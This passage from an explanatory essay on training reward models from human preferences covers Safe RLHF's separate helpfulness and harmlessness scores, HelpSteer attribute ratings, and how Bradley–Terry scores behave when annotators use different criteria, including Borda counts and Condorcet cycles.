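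However, the improvement in agreement is modest and may not be reliable. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as when annotators gave a single preference in Safe RLHF. The two studies used different responses, so this comparison is rough, but asking separate questions doesn't guarantee high agreement.

### A reward and a cost

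Dai and colleagues trained two models on the separate labels. The reward model learns from the helpfulness labels in the usual way. The cost model learns from the harmlessness labels, and gives higher scores to more harmful responses. It also uses the annotators' verdict on whether each response is safe. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the penalty for one comparison is

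$$-\ln\sigma(C(y_1)-C(y_2)) \;-\; \ln\sigma(s_1\,C(y_1)) \;-\; \ln\sigma(s_2\,C(y_2))$$

where $C$ is the cost, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Suppose the annotators mark response A on ibuprofen as unsafe and B as safe, and the cost model gives them scores of 1 and −2. The total penalty is 0.49. Adding 10 to both scores would not change an ordinary reward model's penalty, but here it raises the total to about 8.

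A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, while a reward of zero has no such meaning. Reward scores can show only that one response is better than another, but costs can also show that both are unacceptable. In tests, the cost model put responses on the correct side of the boundary 95.6% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two. The boundary's accuracy depends on the annotators' safety labels, though, and an annotator who missed the dangerous limit in A would probably mark A as safe.

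Training then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{maximize average } R(x,y) \quad \text{subject to average } C(x,y) \le \tau$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a response. To solve this, the algorithm maximizes

$$\text{average } R(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\big(\text{average } C(x,y) - \tau\big)$$

and keeps adjusting $\lambda$, the weight on harm. When the average cost is above the threshold, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. When it is below, $\lambda$ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

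Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep the cost of every response below zero, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost. If nine responses have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −1, which satisfies a threshold of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

The method was applied to a small model, Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of the model's responses to the test prompts as harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds. People also rated it as much more helpful than before.

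### Gains over a single preference

Two of the Peking University projects compared separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness with a single preference that weighed both together. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from. Alpaca 1, 2 and 3 are based on successive generations of Llama.

| Project and model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
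|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B | 65.1% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 82.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every comparison, by 14 to 21 points in BeaverTails but only 0.4 to 6 points in the later *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The later figures probably estimate the benefit better, because they cover three models instead of one and come from a project that collected both kinds of annotation on the same pairs.

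Even these figures don't isolate the effect of what annotators were asked, because the training method changed along with the labels. Only the models trained on separate labels used the adjustable $\lambda$. The method itself seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues kept the separate labels but subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, none of the seven weights they tried did as well as the adjustable one. A fairer test of the labels would compare a single preference with separate labels combined at a fixed weight.

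### Later versions

Recent work has mostly kept the two scores and changed how it combines them. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to prompts with images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for breaking the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model is writing, without changing the model. It also describes two methods that address the weakness of an average. HC-RLHF requires a high probability that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harmfulness scores.

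These methods still depend on what the original annotators understood by "helpful" and "harmless". *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) evaluates its models partly with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. *GD²PO* (2026), which deals with conflicts between rewards, uses helpfulness and safety models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. If annotators missed a kind of harm in the original data, combining the scores better won't recover it, and an evaluation with models trained on the same labels may not reveal the gap.

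### Who sets the trade-off

Annotators who give a single overall preference decide how much a risk should count against a useful answer, but someone else has to decide this if they label helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

Suppose response A on ibuprofen has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. If the combined score is $R-\lambda C$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1, A wins by 2.9 to 2.2. If $\lambda$ is 1, B wins by 4 to 2. B scores higher than A whenever $\lambda$ is above one third, even though the annotators' labels stay the same.

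Developers make this choice in several ways. Anthropic chose the proportions of the two kinds of data, and when its early chatbots became too cautious, it trained them on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Dai and colleagues say requires developers to adjust the weights by hand. Their method adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, but they still had to choose the threshold, which they set at 0 for the first round and −3 for the next two. The lower threshold required responses to be much safer on average.

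The same threshold can also produce different behavior with a different set of training prompts. If most of the prompts are harmless questions about cooking, the average cost will be low, $\lambda$ will fall, and training will put less pressure on the model to refuse the occasional request for a bomb recipe.

When the developer makes this decision instead of the annotators, it can change its priorities without collecting new labels, and annotators don't have to guess what those priorities are. The developer can also publish a threshold, whereas tens of thousands of preference labels reveal little about what a company wants, even if it releases them all, as *Constitutional AI* points out.

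But an annotator can weigh the two values differently for each request. InstructGPT's rule for conflicts required this by making an exception for low-stakes tasks. At any point in training, $\lambda$ is the same for every prompt. Using the same value would be reasonable if the cost measured how much damage a response could do, but like a reward score, it mainly reflects how reliably annotators notice a difference. Ji and colleagues recorded three levels of severity in PKU-SafeRLHF, from minor harm that people recover from unaided to severe harm to whole groups. They used those levels to train a content filter, but their formula for the cost model includes only whether each response is harmful.

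## Rating several attributes alongside an overall preference

A project can learn how an annotator trades helpfulness against harmlessness by asking her to score each response on several attributes and also give an overall preference. Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness don't show this. The scores can also help explain her preference. Suppose she prefers response A, which gives the wrong daily limit for ibuprofen. She probably cared more about something else if she scored it low for correctness, and probably missed the error if she scored it high.

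### The HelpSteer ratings

Nvidia has built the best-documented datasets of this kind. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, complained that existing preference datasets don't specify what makes one response more helpful than another, so models trained on them can learn to favor length. They had about 200 annotators score responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four attributes that they thought contributed to it:

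- correctness (the response includes all pertinent facts and has no errors)
- coherence (it is consistent and clear)
- complexity (writing it would take expertise)
- verbosity (it contains a lot of detail)

This definition of correctness covers accuracy and completeness, so both ibuprofen answers could lose points, A for its wrong limit and B for what it leaves out. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell these faults apart.

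In the follow-up dataset, HelpSteer2 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators scored each response. The table shows how closely each attribute tracked helpfulness in the two datasets, and how well the HelpSteer2 annotators agreed, measured by weighted kappa.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
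|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone explained 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness scores (the square of the correlation between the two). Adding the other three attributes raised this only to 73.0%. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explained 89%.

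These figures may understate how much coherence matters. HelpSteer2's responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so annotators rarely had an incoherent response to mark down.

Annotators didn't agree more about specific attributes than about a broad one like helpfulness, even before the researchers cleaned the data. However, kappa tends to be low when most responses get similar scores, as they did for coherence. The later rise in agreement is hard to interpret because the researchers clarified the guidelines, which may have given annotators a more uniform standard, but also kept only the three most similar annotations of each response and discarded about half of all annotations overall.

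### From five ratings to one preference

After scoring both responses, the HelpSteer2 annotators said which they preferred and by how much, and wrote a justification. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good, so a direct choice records small differences that a five-point scale loses. Some of these preferences may also reflect qualities that annotators didn't count as part of helpfulness.

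The correlation might have been lower if different people had given the scores and the preferences, because someone who has just scored response A at 2 and response B at 4 would look careless if she then chose A.

The guidelines also defined "better" for the overall question by ranking four considerations: following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If only one answer was correct, annotators were supposed to call it "much better", and if two answers tied in every other way, they were supposed to prefer the shorter. The results therefore show how attributes relate to a preference under these rules, and are weaker evidence about what people would choose without them.

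The researchers used a language model to classify which attributes the justifications mentioned. It found helpfulness in 77.5%, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. That may be right, but as in PRISM, the stated reasons may reveal little about which features of the text shaped the preference. An annotator who found one response more convincing because of its headings could sincerely write that it was more helpful.

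Nvidia's next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), relies on the overall verdict. Annotators compared more than 40,000 pairs and justified each choice in a sentence or two, without scoring the five attributes. They used the same scale throughout, but their criteria depended on the task. People judging code checked whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, while people judging multilingual tasks penalized replies in the wrong language.

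### Reward models trained on scores and on choices

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a fair comparison between two kinds of reward model, because the same annotators both scored the responses and chose between them. A regression reward model learns to predict the scores by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the annotators' average. A Bradley–Terry model learns only from which response the annotators preferred.

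The researchers also tried a version of Bradley–Terry that uses the strength of each preference. It multiplies the usual penalty by $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$-m \ln P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

The table shows results on RewardBench, which tests how often a model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

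| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with preference strength | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |
| Model that writes a justification and then chooses | 88.1 |

Models trained on scores and models trained on choices were about equally good, and models trained on both were slightly better. The differences are small, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* later dismissed the test as nearly saturated and full of artifacts, so I would not read much into any one difference.

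The model trained on all five attributes did no better than the model trained on helpfulness alone, even though it had the advantage that the researchers used RewardBench itself to find the best weights for its five predictions. There is little sign that the extra attributes improve a model's judgment of which response is better, though they help a developer understand a score, since they can show that a response is long but incorrect.

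Regression scores also mean the same thing across prompts, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. A 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, whereas the best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 instead of human annotators scored about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and separately gave each an overall score. A reward model trained on the average of the four scores, together with other open datasets, predicted 71.0% of human choices across four test sets. A model trained with the overall score in place of the average predicted 69.9%.

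About three-quarters of that small gain came from one test set, where accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.2%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate scores are more precise, but note that GPT-4 scored attributes for four responses together and gave overall scores one response at a time. Comparing the responses might have made its scores more consistent, whether it was rating attributes or overall quality.

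### Summaries and explanations

OpenAI's summarization project had annotators score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that coverage correlated strongly with overall quality across models. Training on human feedback improved coverage more than the other attributes.

The wording of the overall question may have contributed to this. It asked how good the summary was "at representing the post", which is close to asking how much of the post it covered. Coherence could explain little of the difference in overall ratings because every model scored highly on it.

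In one pair of summaries, coverage and accuracy conflicted. The original post was by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was having problems with her bridal party. Summary A mentioned both topics but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B said only that she feared she would cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed most of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

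Accuracy seems to matter more in mathematics and logic. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied the explanations that models write when solving problems. Three language models scored the explanations on 12 attributes, and the researchers trained a predictor to guess from those scores which explanation people preferred. By their estimate, correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the attributes that most influenced its guesses across two datasets.

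Li and colleagues define plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of whether it is. A wrong but believable explanation could therefore win votes, much as response A might. The voters didn't score the attributes, though, and a ranking of the strongest influences doesn't show how much of the preference all 12 attributes explain together.

MultiPref could provide more direct evidence of annotators' priorities. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the dataset's 10,461 pairs of responses, which annotators compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. A researcher could select the pairs in which an annotator rated one response more helpful and the other more truthful, then count how often annotators preferred the more helpful one overall. Those pairs would be much better evidence than pairs in which an annotator rated one response better on every attribute.

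### Turning scores back into a verdict

A developer who has attribute scores still needs a single number to train a language model in the usual way. The simplest method is to use the same weights for every prompt. UltraFeedback weights its four attributes equally. HelpSteer2 uses

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

and gives complexity and verbosity no weight. The researchers chose these numbers because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, so the weights reflect the priorities built into that test.

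Suppose annotators scoring the ibuprofen answers take two points off A's correctness for its daily limit and one point off B for leaving out useful facts.

| | Response A | Response B | HelpSteer2 weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Verbosity | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

B wins by 6.15 to 5.35 with the HelpSteer2 weights, but A wins by 6.95 to 6.55 with the alternative weights. The alternative weights differ only in counting detail in a response's favor, and any weight on verbosity above about 0.27 reverses the result.

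A developer can instead learn the weights from preferences. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), a language model scores each response on a list of features, and a logistic regression predicts people's choices from the differences between the scores. Researchers use the same kind of regression to analyze existing labels, but here its output becomes the reward. The weights are easy to read, but they reflect whatever standard the annotators used, including any undue preference for longer responses.

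Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, get more information from each choice by also asking people which features mattered. In their main example, people choose between two mushrooms. If someone mentions color and shape but not weight, the method treats weight as irrelevant, swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same label. This is sensible when people know what influenced them, but an annotator who chose response A partly for its length and mentioned only its helpful content would teach the model that length had made no difference.

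Fixed and learned weights can both be wrong for a particular prompt. ArmoRM, the reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), therefore lets the weights vary:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

Here $s_k$ is the response's score on attribute $k$, and $g_k$ is the weight that a small "gating" network assigns after reading the prompt $x$. The full model also adjusts the result to reduce bias. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing reward models, ArmoRM has 19 attributes, and treating it as if its weights were fixed would be misleading.

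The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so a pharmacology student and a patient who type the same question about ibuprofen get the same weights. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) addresses differences between people by using HelpSteer2's attributes to define many targets, then testing how well a model can adapt to each.

### Problems with attribute scores

An annotator's score for one attribute may depend on another attribute, as Hosking and colleagues found with factual errors and irrelevance. Correct answers are usually more helpful, which could explain some of HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, but annotators may also have formed a general impression of each response and used it for both scores.

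Some definitions also overlap. UltraFeedback describes helpful answers as useful and correct, and truthful ones as consistent with real-world knowledge. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses similar scoring prompts, honesty depends partly on whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. Response A's confident error could therefore lower its scores for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A developer who averaged the scores would then count one mistake three times without having decided to give it that much weight.

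Any list of attributes may also leave out something important. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that HelpSteer's attributes were "not exhaustive". They left out creativity and humor because these qualities help only with some tasks. That omission matters more when annotators rate wedding toasts than when they rate answers about dosage. Formatting was third in the guidelines for HelpSteer2's overall preference, but annotators never scored it separately.

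Sometimes no suitable list of attributes may exist. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size in themselves. Annotators could likewise prefer one poem to another without having preferences about individual features.

The most serious doubt is whether helpfulness is distinct from overall preference. HelpSteer treats it as the overall result of the other attributes, and in HelpSteer2 it predicts the preference very closely, so these annotators may have used "helpful" to mean "better". If so, the correlation of 0.90 shows that people answer much the same question consistently in two formats, but it doesn't explain what makes a response better. The weights on helpfulness and correctness would also be hard to interpret, because when two attributes nearly always rise and fall together, a developer can move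 weight from one to the other without changing many verdicts.

### The case for one verdict

Asking only for an overall choice may be better if attribute scores overlap and miss things. Survey researchers have compared ratings with rankings for decades. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick, who found in 1985 that the two formats captured overall preferences about equally well but revealed different aspects of them. In 2000, John McCarty and L. J. Shrum found that forced rankings distinguished people's values more finely than ratings did.

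Some exam researchers favor overall choices for marking essays. In comparative judgment, a method based on Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, examiners read two essays and choose the better one, without awarding separate marks for structure, argument and spelling. A statistical model much like Bradley–Terry turns many such choices into a scale. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) covered 49 assessments that used the method. A reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons for each piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

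This shows that people can produce a stable ranking without a list of criteria. But much of the stability comes from repeated judgments. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each response appeared in only one pair, usually with three to five judges. Many projects collect a single label. A stable ranking also doesn't require a shared standard, since it may just reflect the mix of examiners.

Early evaluations at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, asked people to score translations for fluency (is it good English?) and adequacy (does it keep the meaning?). In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2007) found low agreement between annotators, with a kappa of 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, compared with 0.37 when annotators ranked whole translations. The fluency and adequacy scores were also so closely correlated that the researchers doubted whether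 people could separate the two. WMT then replaced the scores with ranking.

Part of the improvement came from asking for less detail. When the researchers used the fluency and adequacy scores only to see which translation was rated higher, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. Ranking still produced higher agreement, but by a smaller margin.

WMT later replaced ranking with a single score from 0 to 100, and some researchers then returned to more detailed judgments. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each error and its severity, usually counting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Three human translations from English to German averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points per segment, and the best machine system averaged 2.02. WMT's overall scores had placed some of the human translations below machine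 systems.

The professionals probably noticed errors that other raters had missed, but their expertise may have mattered as much as the method. Marking errors is also easier in translation, where annotators can check the translation against the original text. A chatbot's answer often has no such reference, and someone still has to decide how much each error counts. If annotators marked every useful fact missing from response B as a minor error, six omissions would outweigh the dangerous limit in response A.

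## What a single reward score means when the criterion varies

Suppose every annotator compares responses on the same value, such as how well an answer would guide someone treating their own back pain. Each annotator estimates how much of that value each response has, with some random error each time, and picks the response with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, equally large for every response, and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The score then measures how much of the shared value a response has. Its zero point is arbitrary and its unit depends on the size of the errors, so careful annotators would produce bigger score gaps between the same responses than careless ones.

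Annotators who apply different criteria don't fit this description, even if none of them ever makes a mistake.

### Averaging over unrecorded criteria

Let $q_k$ be the share of labels for which the annotator used criterion $k$, and $P_k$ the chance that A wins when she uses it. A label drawn at random comes from criterion $k$ with probability $q_k$, and A then wins with probability $P_k$. If nobody recorded the criterion, the labels can reveal only the total:

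$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sum_k q_k\,P_k(\text{A chosen over B})$$

The criterion is one kind of hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same average for other kinds, including who the annotator is, facts she knew that are missing from the reward model's input, and momentary errors of judgment. In *MiCRo* (2025), the shares depend on the prompt, so safety could count for more in questions about medicine than in requests for poems.

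Even if the annotators using each criterion follow a Bradley–Terry model, their averaged choice probabilities generally don't, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose three responses differ only in accuracy. Half the annotators judge accuracy, and for them A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. The other half judge warmth, so they choose at random. Overall, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rates predicts that A beats C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, because half the annotators still choose at random.

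Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the scores that come closest to predicting how often annotators preferred each response in a pair. Pairs that annotators compared more often count for more.

### A slight preference against a large one

Take a new pair of answers, to a question about cleaning mold off bathroom tiles. Answer B is slightly more helpful because it has one extra tip, but it also tells the user to mix bleach with vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas. Answer A is far safer. In 60% of labels the annotator compares helpfulness, in 40% she compares safety, and nobody makes a mistake. B therefore wins 60% of the time, and the score gap in its favor is

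$$\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$$

The gap depends on how many labels favor B, not on how much safer A is, so it would be the same if B's only fault were not mentioning gloves.

Annotators' mistakes would help the score reflect the size of a difference, because people make more mistakes when the difference is small. Suppose B leads by 0.5 among annotators judging helpfulness, who choose it only 62% of the time, while A leads by 5 among those judging safety, who choose it 99% of the time. B now wins just 38% of all comparisons, so A gets the higher score. But doubling the safety gap to 10 would hardly change B's share of wins, since the annotators judging safety were already almost unanimous.

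Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US federal aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms students who can't afford college without them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that if the score fully reflected the strength of preferences, a few people with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

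Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats training on preferences as a form of voting. In the bathroom example, this would erase the 40% of labels that favored A. B would win every time, and the labels would not limit how large the gap between the two reward scores should be.

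### A cycle with no winner

Now suppose that annotators use three criteria equally often, again without error, and that each criterion ranks three responses differently:

- accuracy ranks them A, B, C
- brevity ranks them B, C, A
- warmth ranks them C, A, B

A beats B on accuracy and warmth, so it wins two-thirds of their comparisons. B likewise wins two-thirds of its comparisons with C, and C wins two-thirds of its comparisons with A. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

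If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, as they did for the single annotator with circular preferences. The model predicts 50% for each pair, however many labels there are, when the true figure is 67%.

The tie also depends on annotators comparing each pair equally often. If they compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best-fitting scores would be 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. C would rank above B, although annotators prefer B in two-thirds of comparisons between the two.

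Equal scores can mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, that annotators split evenly, or that their preferences form a cycle. They can't show that two responses are incommensurable. This is because a single reward function presupposes that one option is better or that the two are equal, as Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both examples. Whatever the hidden context, ranking responses by their learned scores gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the responses it might face.

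Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the model predicts too low an average win rate for a response, raising its score improves the fit, and if the prediction is too high, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the two rates are therefore equal:

$$\text{average over opponents } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \text{Borda count of } y$$

where $r(y)$ is the response's score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry function. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

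The original theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that pairs are drawn evenly from a fixed set of responses, and that training can set each response's score freely. Halpern and colleagues relax the second assumption. If some responses appear more often than others, comparisons against them count for more.

Real reward models don't meet the third condition, because one network computes all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for some sets of responses, this makes a simple linear reward model rank one response above another when every annotator prefers the second. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

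Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value across contexts if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Differences between criteria probably don't affect all responses so evenly. Annotators judging by helpfulness and annotators judging by safety would mostly prefer the same responses about soup recipes but different responses about bleach, so the variation is greatest for the responses that a developer has most reason to worry about.

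### How the other responses affect a score

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, so changing those responses can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of annotators of equal size, each following its own Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
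| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two responses appear equally often in the data. With the same annotator preferences, the second response gets the highest score if the third makes up 2% of the responses that annotators see, but the first does if the third makes up 4%. The first two almost tie with each other, but annotators prefer the first to the third 57% of the time and the second to the third only 52% of the time, so showing the third more often puts the first ahead.

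Near-duplicates have the same effect, and they are common because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. If a developer adds a copy of A to the cycle above, C wins 56% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 44%. The copy gives C another opponent it usually beats and gives B another opponent it usually loses to. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

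Borda counts also favor compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value (1, against 1.33 for the others), but they win 50.3% of their comparisons and so get the highest score.

To see how often sampling matters with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated what different political groups thought of the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the winner in 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. The rankings for the other four-fifths of the questions stayed the same however the researchers varied the sampling. These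 results are for survey options, not chatbot responses.

### What one label per pair can't show

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three extreme explanations for why annotators might split evenly between two responses. The table shows what further questions would reveal in each case.

| Explanation for the even split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator changes her answer | Annotators choose a tie if they can |
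|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 50% chance of choosing either response | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks neither is better but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that when each person gives one anonymous label and has no tie button, no statistical test can tell the three cases apart, however many labels there are. Asking the same people again identifies the second case, and offering a tie identifies the third. In their model, lasting disagreement between people is exactly twice the difference between the first two columns. Both rates must come from the same pairs, so a developer can't combine the disagreement rate from one study with the repeat rate from another.

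Having annotators label the same pair again still doesn't identify their criterion. In the bathroom example, an annotator who always judges safety would give the same answer every time. So would an annotator who never learned that bleach and vinegar are dangerous together, and a developer could mistake her ignorance for a lasting preference. An annotator who switched between safety and helpfulness at random, choosing B 60% of the time, would change her answer 48% of the time. An annotator who had no criterion and chose B at the same rate would change hers just as often.

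If the criterion is recorded with each label, the developer can train separate scores for helpfulness and safety, as in Safe RLHF. But when every annotator picks the same response as safer, the labels are the same whether that response is slightly safer or much safer.

A developer who didn't record criteria could ask about them afterwards. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a model infer which qualities mattered in a person's choice, describe them in plain language and let the person correct them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, each with about 450 people, corrections improved predictions of new choices. This may be harder for chatbot responses, because the qualities the method found accounted for about 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, movies and wines.

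Linking several labels to the same person also helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to work out which types of annotator exist and how common they are, under fairly mild assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, reports a result that requires rankings of three or more responses, which also link several comparisons by one person. In the cycle example, full rankings would show that annotators gave only three of the six possible orders, but separate pairs would not. InstructGPT's contractors gave full rankings, but training split the rankings into pairs.

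The average value of a response to users is harder to recover. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that ranking models by average value requires several comparisons of the same two models by the same user on the same task. The number needed grows slowly as the models get closer, in proportion to the logarithm of one over the gap between them. Arena's January 2024 data contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user across all subjects. The method also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, but someone who remembers her first choice may repeat it.

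Spizzirri's main point in *The Specification Trap* (2026) is that facts about what people chose don't determine what a model ought to do, and no labeling scheme changes that. The paper also argues that more data on behavior can never show whether a choice expressed a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. As a claim about causes, this is too strong, because repeated labels can often distinguish a whim from a commitment.

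### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can allow for a response whose value depends on the criterion by predicting a range of scores, as the models Zhang and colleagues used to find divided pairs do. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach distributional preference learning. One version predicts an average and a spread for each response, and another assigns probabilities to evenly spaced scores.

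They tested both on HH-RLHF without giving the models information about which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness. To estimate the effect of hidden context, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. For the version with an average and a spread, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The drop to 0.53 is a sign that the combined labels mix different standards, but it doesn't show what those standards are.

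The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
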